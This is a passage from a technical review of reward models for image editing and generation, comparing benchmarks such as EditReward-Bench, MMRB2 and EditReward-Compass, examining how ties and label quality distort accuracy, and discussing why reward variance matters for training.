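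Training on the human pairs raised the model's accuracy on the developers' test from 75.4% to 82.2%. This put it ahead of Seed-1.5-VL, the VLM that had written its questions, which scored 79.3%. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters improved by less than three points. Accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) also rose, from 73.3% to 78.2%, so the gain isn't limited to the developers' own annotators.

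Several of these reward models have versions that start from the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so differences in the base model can't explain their results:

| Reward model | Source of the labels | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore, one run | GPT-4.1 | 65.9 |
| EditScore, four runs | GPT-4.1 | 72.7 |
| Edit-R1 before the human pairs | Several VLMs | 73.3 |
| Edit-R1 | Several VLMs and 10,000 human pairs | 78.2 |
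| EditReward | 200,000 human pairs | 79.2 |
| Joint Reward Modeling | 200,000 human pairs and GPT-5's critiques | 83.7 |

All the models that learned from human preferences did better than those that learned only from other models. Edit-R1 came within a point of EditReward with a twentieth as many human preference pairs, so teaching a model to reason first may reduce the number of human judgments it needs. The models also differ in training method and amount of training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

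Human preferences also have gaps. Guo and colleagues' annotators gave little weight to consistency, because they chose mainly by how well the edit followed the instruction and how good the image looked. In one example, the instruction was to change the style of a garage with two sports cars in it, but the edit also turned both cars into different models. Edit-R1 answered "no" to both questions about the cars, but treated them as not central to the instruction and gave the edit 7 out of 10.

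Guo and colleagues also used Edit-R1 to train the editor FLUX.1 Kontext and asked people to compare its edits with the original version's. The share who preferred the trained version was 23 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the original.

### EditHF-1M and HP-Edit

For EditHF-1M, Xu and colleagues collected separate human judgments of how well each edit preserves the original image, so a reward model can learn consistency directly. The dataset has about a million edits of 44,300 images, made by 23 editors and covering 43 kinds of task. Three annotators ranked each image's edits separately on preservation and two other aspects, and their rankings were averaged for training.

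The dataset's 29.1 million preference pairs come from these rankings. A group of 23 edits gives 253 pairs for each aspect, so the pairs represent only about 133,000 averaged rankings. Many of the pairs are easy, because the editors range from one that beat about 18 of its 22 rivals on average to one that beat about two. At least five people also rated each of 49,400 edits on each aspect, which allows comparisons between edits of different images.

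The resulting reward model, EditHF, learns in three stages. It first learns to sort edits into five levels from "bad" to "excellent", then to predict the human ratings as numbers, and finally it learns from the pairs, beginning with those furthest apart in the rankings. On the dataset's own test images, its accuracy was 78% when trained on the ratings without the pairs, 87% to 88% on the pairs without the ratings, and about 92% on both. On EditReward-Bench (Luo), which has different annotators and was not part of the training data, EditHF averaged 77.5% across the aspects.

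Xu and colleagues tested EditHF with DPO on fixed pairs of edits, not with online reinforcement learning. For each instruction, they had EditHF pick the best and worst of 20 edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, then trained that editor on 18,000 of these pairs. Human ratings rose from 75.4 to 78.4 out of 100. Training instead on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked edits in the dataset raised them to 84.3. People made those rankings, which included edits by stronger editors, so the larger gain shows the value of the data more than that of the reward model.

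*HP-Edit* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer human judgments because it didn't train a reward model. For each of eight kinds of edit, people scored 50 to 100 examples from 0 to 5. The developers then refined the instructions for a general VLM until its scores closely matched the human ones. For object replacement, for example, they added a question about whether the original object was completely gone.

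A prompt fitted to the examples used to write it may do worse on new edits, and better instructions may not fix all of the VLM's weaknesses. But the reward was good enough to improve Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an already strong editor, whose average human rating rose from 4.34 to 4.55 out of 5 after online training with Flow-GRPO.

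## How are reward models tested, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most developers test a reward model on pairs of images that people have ranked, and report its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred image gets the higher score. That figure depends on which images make up the pairs, how people agreed on the labels, and how tied scores are counted. Three test sets from 2025 and 2026 differ in all these respects and give quite different impressions of the same models.

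### EditReward-Bench (Luo)

Luo and colleagues took their images and instructions from existing image-editing benchmarks. The instructions cover 13 tasks, from recolouring an object to making several changes at once. Eleven editing models produced the edits, ranging from MagicBrush, a weak model from 2023, to the image version of Gemini 2.5. For each instruction, annotators saw five of the results, chosen at random.

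Two experts discussed the five edits and sorted them into tiers, separately for instruction following, consistency and overall quality. Suppose they ranked edit 3 first, edits 1 and 2 tied for second, and edits 4 and 5 tied for third. This gives eight pairs, such as 3 over 1 and 2 over 5. The two tied pairs are excluded because the experts found those edits equally good. The full set has 3,072 pairs: 944 for instruction following, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality.

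Luo and colleagues tested whether discussion helps by comparing four experts who ranked a sample alone with four pairs of experts who discussed it. Complete agreement rose from 82.88% to 95.00% for consistency and from 79.06% to 90.32% for overall quality, but only from 90.29% to 93.33% for instruction following. A partner may notice a small background change that one person could easily overlook.

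In the final test set, a single pair of experts labelled each case. Luo and colleagues justify this by noting that a single pair's rankings matched the majority more than 97% of the time. This figure is a little high because each pair's own ranking counted towards the majority.

Small differences between models on this test mean little. If the test's 1,238 pairs were independent, an accuracy of 76% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The real margin is wider because one ranking of five edits can produce up to ten pairs, which aren't independent of each other.

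EditReward-Bench (Wu) is a different test set with the same name, published in 2025 by the developers of the reward model EditReward. Its 1,500 comparisons cover eight tasks, and some involve ranking three or four edits instead of two. A random guess puts two edits in the right order half the time, three edits one time in six, and four edits one time in 24. Kan and colleagues ran the same judges on both test sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.6% on EditReward-Bench (Luo). On EditReward-Bench (Wu) it scored 78.2% with two edits, 45.3% with three and 14.9% with four, or 45.0% overall. EditReward itself scored 78.3% on Luo's test set and 38.4% on Wu's. A score of 45% would therefore be among the best results on Wu's test set but a poor result on Luo's.

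### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, usually called MMRB2, which first appeared in December 2025. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including image generation and image editing. Most prompts come from existing benchmarks, but the developers added edits that involve a lot of text or combine up to three input images. The images come from strong 2025 models, such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

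Hu and colleagues first removed the easy pairs, on which at least 90% of 18 VLM judgments agreed. Nine VLMs made these judgments, each comparing the two images in a pair twice, once in each order. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made which image. The researchers also removed pairs if the annotators disagreed strongly, if their average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or if there was no majority. About half of the pairs remained.

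The VLMs under test judge each pair of images in both orders, and both answers count toward the score. A VLM that always picks the first image therefore scores exactly 50%.

The annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of image generation pairs and 96.3% of editing pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge Hu and colleagues tested, scored 74.4% and 74.9% on these tasks, and between 74% and 80% across all four tasks. The filters exaggerate the gap between people and models, because removing easy pairs lowers the judges' scores and removing disputed pairs raises the agreement among people. So a score of 75% on MMRB2 doesn't mean that a judge gets one in four ordinary pairs wrong.

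The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Kan and colleagues compared judges of generated images on MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, a test set from 2024:

| Judge (accuracy in %) | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench with checked labels | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.0 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.2 | 77.0 | 72.7 |

PickScore scores about two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on GenAI-Bench but 13 points lower on MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the output of older generators become less accurate on newer images. A developer who tested only on GenAI-Bench would have picked the less accurate judge for a current generator.

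The middle column shows how much the labels affect measured accuracy. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong preferences in GenAI-Bench, so they had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. Accuracy rose by 9 to 11 points for all four judges in the table. The increase comes partly from removing wrong labels and partly from removing pairs that were hard to judge.

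Hu and colleagues also checked whether scores on their test, MMRB2, predict how well a judge works in best-of-N selection. For each task, two generators or editors, one strong and one weaker, produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven VLMs each chose a winner through a knockout tournament. Judges with higher MMRB2 scores picked better candidates, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, the generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a test of how well images match their prompts.

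On its own, a correlation of 0.8 from only seven judges is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. The agreement across tasks and models makes the link more convincing. But a knockout tournament consists of pairwise comparisons, like the test, so the result is weaker evidence about judges that score images one at a time, and no evidence about online training.

### EditReward-Compass

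The edits in EditReward-Bench (Luo) come from different editors, whose strengths and weaknesses can make the better edit obvious, but in online training all the images in a group come from one policy.

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, a paper from May 2026, introduced a test set that comes closer to training conditions. For most tasks, each group of 12 or 16 edits came from a single editor, with noise added as in Flow-GRPO. Six editors produced about 127,000 edits this way. Open editors often failed at tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, such as drawing the minimum-cost path across a grid, so ten open and commercial models supplied the edits for those tasks.

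Three annotators selected pairs with a clear difference in quality, and five others checked them. A pair was kept only if all five agreed, which left 2,251 pairs. This selection should make the labels very reliable, but it also makes the test easier than training, where the reward model must score every edit in a group, including ones that are almost equally good.

MMRB2 contains both kinds of pair, so its results show how much harder it is to compare images from one model:

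| Judge (accuracy in %) | Edits, same model | Edits, different models | Generated images, same model | Generated images, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.5 | 70.5 | 59.1 | 71.0 |

Every judge did worse when comparing images from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge of edits overall, but GPT-5 did slightly better on the pairs that most resemble training.

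### Why EditScore ranks first on one test and low on another

EditScore-72B, with its scores averaged over four runs, came first on its developers' own test. It scored 76.3% on overall quality, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5. The small EditScore models rank far below general VLMs on EditReward-Compass.

| Judge (accuracy in %) | EditReward-Bench (Luo), overall quality | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Compass, average |
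|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-72B, four runs | 76.3 | – | – |
| EditScore-7B | 65.9 (72.7 with four runs) | 55.6 | 49.1 |
| EditScore based on Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2 | 57.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 61.7 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 73.8 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | – | – | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 74.3 |

It is safer to describe EditScore-72B as level with GPT-5 on this test, because its lead is about ten pairs out of 1,238, well within the margin of error. A second table in the same paper lists the scores as 75.1% and 74.8%, a difference of about four pairs, with no explanation for the change. The two tables also list different consistency accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 43.5% and 51.0%. The paper's confidence intervals don't resolve the uncertainty, because several of them exclude the difference they are supposed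 to describe. For example, EditScore-7B leads its base model by 22.7 points on overall quality, but the interval given for this lead is 7.0 to 14.9.

EditScore ranks low on EditReward-Compass partly because the comparison includes only its small versions. The PreserveReward experiments suggest that the largest version is less affected by the change of test, because EditScore-72B did about equally well on the consistency pairs of EditReward-Bench (Luo) and EditReward-Compass. EditScore-7B's accuracy on such pairs fell from 59.1% on the first to 41.6% on the second. Model size doesn't explain that drop, since both scores are for the same model.

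The tasks probably explain part of that drop. EditReward-Compass covers 36 kinds of edit, including some that depend on chemistry, mathematics or the rules of a game. These pairs aren't harder for every judge. GPT-4.1 scored 74.7% on its instruction-following pairs, compared with 67.3% on EditReward-Bench (Luo), while EditScore-7B fell from 59.2% on EditReward-Bench (Luo) to 50.9%. A small model trained on ordinary edits may lack the knowledge to tell whether an edit shows the right chemical reaction.

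Judges are also less accurate when both edits in a pair come from the same editor. On MMRB2, such pairs lowered the accuracy of all the leading judges of edits, but only by about 4 to 10 points. These pairs could lower EditScore's accuracy more than most judges', because its training data compared edits from five different editors and left out groups with similar scores. This is only a guess based on how its developers built the data.

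The wording of the judge's prompt has a larger effect. EditReward-Compass tested three general VLMs with EditScore's judging prompt and then with its own, more detailed one. Average accuracy on edits with one input image rose by about 9 to 13 points with the more detailed prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B improved the most, from 34.2% to 46.8%. Part of the general VLMs' good results on this test therefore comes from prompts written for it. Still, the EditScore model based on Qwen3-VL-8B reached 55.9% on the full test, so its training helped more than better instructions alone.

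Newer base models make a difference of similar size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.2% on EditReward-Compass, Qwen3-VL-8B 46.5% and Qwen3.5-9B 53.5%, although the three have almost the same number of parameters. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its score rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4.1's. Reasoning also raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 63.3% to 71.8%. This progress explains much of the lead that the general models of 2026 have over EditScore, but not GPT-4.1's lead, since GPT-4.1 is older than EditScore and supplied its training labels.

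Even on EditReward-Bench (Luo), the ranking depends on whether judges score edits separately or compare them side by side. Luo and colleagues had each judge score one edit at a time, whereas Kan and colleagues showed it both edits together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was higher when it was shown both, by 11 points for instruction following, 10 for consistency and 5 for overall quality. Qwen3-VL-8B, also shown both edits, reached 76.9% across all 3,072 pairs. The published results for EditScore-72B with four runs work out at about 75.2% on the same pairs. A general VLM with about a tenth as many parameters can therefore match EditScore-72B if it only has to pick the better of two edits. But most training methods need a score for each image, so separate scoring is usually the more relevant test.

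Given these explanations, EditScore's achievement is narrower than its first place suggests. Its largest version scored ordinary edits about as well as the best commercial models of 2025. Its small versions score edits clearly better than the VLMs they started from, but this skill carries over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of edit.

The averages on EditReward-Compass also need some care. They imply that about two thirds of the pairs concern instruction following, so a judge can rank high while being poor at consistency. The visual quality results seem to rest on only about 148 pairs. EditReward's average of 56.0% is just above that of the better EditScore model, but it leaves out consistency, which EditReward doesn't score and most judges do poorly on. Without the consistency pairs, the EditScore model would average about 57% and rank above EditReward.

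### How ties affect the scores

Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge gives the edit people preferred a higher score than the other edit. A tie therefore counts as an error, even though the judge did not score the wrong edit higher.

Suppose a judge ranks 40 out of 100 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly, and gives equal scores in the other 40. When its scores differ, it is right twice as often as it is wrong, but its accuracy is only 40% because ties count as errors. Breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 60%. A judge that ranked 40 pairs correctly and 60 wrongly, with no ties, would also have an accuracy of 40%, but it would be worse than guessing.

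A judge that scores below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance, because chance is 50% only for a judge that never gives equal scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score of 43.5% on consistency is therefore not enough to support Luo and colleagues' description of it as worse than chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 43.2% on the overall-quality pairs in EditReward-Bench (Luo), but 57.1% on MMRB2, where it compared two edits directly. The pairs and prompts differ, but easier pairs are unlikely to explain the higher score, because Hu and colleagues had removed the easy pairs from MMRB2.

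In experiments by Kao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B tied on about 63% of MMRB2's image pairs, ranked 26.5% correctly, and ranked about 10.5% incorrectly. It was therefore right on roughly 72% of the pairs where it did not tie.

EditReward-Compass probably counts ties as errors too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.7% on the benchmark's consistency pairs, which without ties would mean it preferred the wrong edit almost four times out of five. The judging prompts also use a scale from 1 to 5, which makes ties more likely than EditScore's scale from 0 to 25. Models that give decimal scores, such as EditReward, rarely produce ties and so have an advantage.

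Counting ties as errors is defensible because ties are no use in training, but a wrong ranking is worse because it moves the policy in the wrong direction. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a judge produces each.

Breaking ties probably also explains part of the gain from self-ensembling, as the results for individual aspects suggested. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, but two other results are consistent with it.

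First, most of the gain comes from the second run. It added 5.5 points for EditScore-7B, and the next two runs together added 1.3. For EditScore-72B, the gains were 5.4 and 0.6. The second run halves the variance of the random error, and the next two halve what remains. If averaging helped only by reducing this error, the second run should add roughly twice as much as the next two together, not four or nine times as much. Breaking ties would explain the difference, because averaging two runs already separates most equal scores. EditScore-32B fits this explanation less well, with gains of 3.5 and 1.8 points.

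Second, repetition helps much less when there are few ties to break. Hu and colleagues had VLMs judge 300 MMRB2 examples per task up to nine times each and took the majority answer. GPT and Gemini models gained only about one point, and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. These are different models, and a majority vote isn't an average, so the comparison is only suggestive. Counting correct, wrong and tied pairs separately for one run and for four would settle the question.

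### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, however far apart the two scores are. The size of that gap matters in training, because an image's advantage depends on how far its score is from the group's average.

Suppose a group contains 12 edits. The reward model puts the 11 better edits in the right order, with scores from 14.0 to 15.0, but gives the worst edit a 25 because it misses a serious fault. It orders 55 of the 66 possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, which is higher than any judge's average on EditReward-Compass. But the mean score is about 15.4, so all 11 better edits have negative advantages, and the policy would move away from them and towards the worst edit.

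The tests also don't measure whether a reward model gives different scores to equally good outputs, because all three leave out pairs that people found equally good or couldn't agree on. They don't penalize a reward model for scoring two equally good edits 14 and 16, but in training that difference pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring edit even though it is no better.

A test can only cover the kinds of image that existed when its developers collected it. Even the noisy single-editor samples in EditReward-Compass come from editors that hadn't yet been trained on the reward model under test. As training continues, the policy may start to make images with faults that are rare or absent in the test pairs. High accuracy on the test doesn't show that the reward model would give those images low scores.

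## Does a more accurate reward model train a better image model?

A more accurate reward model usually trains a better image model, as long as the difference in accuracy is large. The most direct test is to train the same image model several times, changing only the reward model. Small differences in accuracy are harder to interpret because training results also vary by chance.

### One editor, five rewards

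Luo and colleagues trained the editor OmniGen2 using Flow-GRPO with each of five rewards, keeping the other settings the same. For both EditScore models, the reward was the average of four runs per edit. Scores are out of 10 on GEdit-Bench and out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) (%) | GEdit-Bench, semantic | GEdit-Bench, visual quality | GEdit-Bench, overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
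|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | – | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2 | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B | 72.7 | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore based on Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 | 3.62 |

Editors trained with more accurate reward models had higher overall scores on GEdit-Bench, with one exception. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than EditScore-7B, but the editor trained with it scored 0.05 higher. GPT-4.1 also judges GEdit-Bench, which may have raised that editor's score.

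Training with EditScore-7B also raised the score of a different editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, from 6.15 to 6.87, with gains in both the semantic score and visual quality. OmniGen2 learned faster and ended up better when the reward was averaged over four scoring runs per edit instead of taken from one.

The training method mattered at least as much as the reward. With EditScore-7B as the reward, Luo and colleagues raised OmniGen2's score by 0.53 points, to 7.21, by replacing Flow-GRPO with TempFlow-GRPO, which gives more weight to the denoising steps where the image is still mostly noise. That gain was twice EditScore-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Group size also had an effect. With 288 images per training step, groups of 8, 12 and 16 gave scores of 7.07, 7.21 and 6.90. Larger groups give a steadier average to compare each image with, but leave room for fewer prompts per step.

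It is therefore risky to compare reward models across papers that used different settings. Even the untrained FLUX.1 Kontext received different scores: 6.15 in these experiments, 6.31 in those of Yang and colleagues, and 5.77 in those of Guo and colleagues, who developed Edit-R1.

### Do general VLMs fail as rewards?

As a reward model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B left OmniGen2 slightly worse than before. The 72B version produced about a third of EditScore-7B's gain on GEdit-Bench, and its training curve was unstable. But on ImgEdit-Bench it raised the score from 3.40 to 3.60, almost as far as EditScore-7B's 3.63. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that even the largest open VLMs "fail to provide an effective learning signal" is therefore too strong for the 72B version. GPT-4.1, also a general VLM, did about as well as EditScore-7B.

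On GEdit-Bench, the editor trained with EditScore-7B outscored the one trained with the 72B model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.45 points for the difference. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the benchmark's edits, so it is evidence that this one editor is better than the other, but not that EditScore-7B would win again if both editors were retrained from scratch.

Newer general VLMs have had mixed results as reward models. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with Qwen3-VL-32B as the reward, which raised its GEdit-Bench score by 0.11 but lowered its ImgEdit-Bench score by 0.07. Their own specialised 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the scores by 0.30 and 0.07 respectively. They found that the general models often overlook small changes and so score edits too high. HP-Edit showed with the same editor that better instructions can help.

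Another option is not to ask the VLM for a judgment at all. For generated images, *Read It Back* uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the prompt when it sees the image:

r = average of log P(next token of the prompt | earlier tokens, image)

If the prompt asks for two cats and the image shows five, the probability of the word "two" drops, and the reward drops with it. Some words are easier to guess than others whatever the image shows, but this affects all the images for a prompt equally and cancels out when the method compares them. With Qwen3-VL-30B as the reward model, the method raised the GenEval score of the generator BAGEL by 4.3 points. A general VLM may therefore provide a useful reward even if the scores it writes are poor.

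### When the reward and the judge are related

GPT-4.1 supplied EditScore's training labels and also scores the edits in GEdit-Bench. The reward and the benchmark use similar instructions, both taken from VIEScore, and the same geometric mean. Part of OmniGen2's gain may therefore come from errors that EditScore and GPT-4.1 share.

Luo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. One is that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 ranked two trained editors in the same order. But these editors came from a separate experiment, described below, in which both rewards were versions of EditScore. GPT-5 didn't score the untrained OmniGen2, so its ratings can't show how much of the improvement in the main experiment is real.

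The other is EmuEdit, a test set that doesn't use GPT-4.1 as a judge. Two of its measures, CLIP-I and DINO, compare the edited image with the original. The third, CLIP-O, compares the edited image with a caption of the intended result.

| Reward in training | CLIP-I | DINO | CLIP-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.871 | 0.814 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.884 | 0.843 | 0.312 |
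| EditScore-7B | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.310 |
| EditScore based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.310 |

EditScore-7B has the best results on the first two measures, but an editor that returned every photo unchanged would get a perfect score on both. The third measure hardly changed. The EmuEdit results therefore suggest that training made OmniGen2 preserve more of the original without matching the caption any less, but they are weak evidence that it follows instructions better.

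Other experiments give better evidence that the gains are real. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training with EditReward raised OmniGen2's GEdit-Bench score by 0.77, even though EditReward didn't learn from GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge. People also preferred FLUX.1 Kontext's edits after Guo and colleagues trained it with Edit-R1. Luo and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the editors trained with EditScore, so it's unknown how much of that gain people would notice.

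### GPT-5's labels and the spread of scores

Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 separately with two versions of EditScore-7B, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5.

| | GPT-4.1 labels | GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labelling model (%) | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | 2.868 | 2.533 |
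| Trained editor, judged by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Trained editor, judged by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-5 is the more accurate judge, but its labels led to a slightly worse editor. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance of the scores, and conclude that variance can matter more for training than the labelling model's accuracy.

The two reward models were equally accurate, so this isn't a case of a more accurate reward model training a worse editor. The editors' scores also differ by only 0.083 points. Neither editor improved much on the untrained OmniGen2's 6.28, and the one trained with GPT-5's labels gained about 0.01.

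Luo and colleagues report one training run for each set of labels. Yang and colleagues trained OmniGen2 three times with the same reward and similar settings, and the gain on GEdit-Bench had a standard deviation of 0.06. If the runs with EditScore vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.085, and two runs with the same reward would differ by 0.083 or more about a third of the time. The agreement with GPT-5's scores doesn't rule out chance, because both judges scored the same two editors and a lucky training run would raise the scores from both.

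### Why a reward has to separate the policy's outputs

The idea that variance matters comes from research on language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training can be extremely slow even when the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of outputs and has one adjustable number for each. Raising the number for output y makes y more probable. The effect of a small increase on the expected reward is

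π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of y. Suppose the policy produces two outputs equally often. If their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the effects are +0.2 and −0.2. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the effects are +0.005 and −0.005. Both rewards put the better output first, so both have an accuracy of 100%, but the slope that training follows is 40 times as steep with the first.

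Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards for outputs that the policy itself produces for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such outputs. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum. The same limit applies to the improvement in true quality, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure.

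Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can rank everything correctly and still have very low variance, giving almost the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce. An inaccurate reward model can train the policy faster if it scores one good output much higher than the rest. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates a weak editor's edits might give nearly equal scores to a strong editor's, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

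Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgment, treating its scores as the true reward, and trained five other reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia. The researchers also made a compressed version of the true reward, with the same ranking but smaller differences between scores. The table shows some of these rewards, adjusted to a common scale.

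| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs (%) | Accuracy on other outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained half on Pythia's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed reward improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the training data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Combining variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94, while accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain. These figures come from only about six rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the model, so they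 don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer training, the learned rewards stopped improving true quality sooner than the true reward did.

Among the five reward models that learned from preferences, the one most accurate on other models' outputs was the worst at ranking Pythia's (last column of the table). This matters for image models because EditReward-Bench (Luo), which compares edits from different editors, has a similar weakness.

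In best-of-N selection, by contrast, only the ranking matters, and a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that averaging four runs of EditScore, which makes it more accurate, led to better picks for all three editors they tested.

### Does variance explain the result with GPT-5's labels?

The main experiments of Razin and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracts an average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, whereas Flow-GRPO does both. The standard deviation of the scores from one version of EditScore is 13% larger than that of the other. If that were the only difference between the two sets of scores, the division would cancel it and the two editors would receive identical updates.

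*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a case of this in language models. The reward punishes wrong answers more severely when the model has been told to answer only if very confident. In a group with two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a mild punishment and a severe one, so the model learned little from that difference.

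A wider spread of scores can still help if real differences in quality grow relative to the reward model's errors. Suppose the true quality of the edits in a group and the reward model's random errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reward model will then rank 75% of pairs correctly. Doubling only the quality differences raises this to 85%. Doubling both the quality differences and the errors leaves it at 75% and has no effect on training after the division. Doubling only the errors also widens the spread, but lowers the accuracy to 65%.

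Noise does the most damage when the real differences are small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in a normalised update, and this limit is inversely proportional to the reward variance for the prompt. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps when they are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together. Language models trained with such a noisy reward improved more without the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement without it, for a reward with finely graded scores.

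The standard deviations of the two EditScore versions alone don't show whether the wider spread came from differences in edit quality or from scoring errors. If GPT-4.1's labels had taught the reward model to separate good edits from bad ones more clearly, it should also have ranked more pairs correctly, but its accuracy was no higher. A wider spread could also help by producing fewer ties, but this test counts ties as errors, so fewer ties should have raised the accuracy too.

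The explanation could still be right if the two reward models differ more on OmniGen2's own edits than on the test. The published standard deviations probably don't show whether they do, because they seem to come from a fixed set of edits rather than from the groups in training. They appear next to the accuracies, and they cover the labelling models as well as the reward models. Part of the spread may therefore be between different instructions, and training removes that part when it subtracts each group's average.

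Testing the explanation would require measuring each reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores within groups of OmniGen2's edits, and doing several training runs with each. Until then, chance is enough to explain a difference of 0.083. The theory is still useful, because a reward model that gives every edit nearly the same score will train the image model poorly unless the small differences between scores are reliable.

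### Later experiments on accuracy and training

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accuracy helps. They trained OmniGen2 with four of the reward models from their comparison of training texts.

| Text in the reward model's training | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) (%) | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques that belong to other edits | 68.3 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
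| None | 79.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Short neutral descriptions | 82.3 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques that justify the score | 85.1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

The versions rank in the same order in all three columns. From the least to the most accurate version, the GEdit-Bench score rose by about 0.03 points for each additional percentage point of accuracy. The total difference of 0.51 is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the step from 0.82 to 0.89 is not.

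Guo and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they trained FLUX.1 Kontext. Their accuracy figures come from their own test, so they aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

| Reward in training | Accuracy (%) | Semantic score | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | – | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| Edit-R1 3B before the human pairs | 69.3 | 6.52 | 6.26 | 5.63 |
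| Edit-R1 3B | 72.0 | 6.67 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| Edit-R1 7B before the human pairs | 75.4 | 6.81 | 7.25 | 6.20 |
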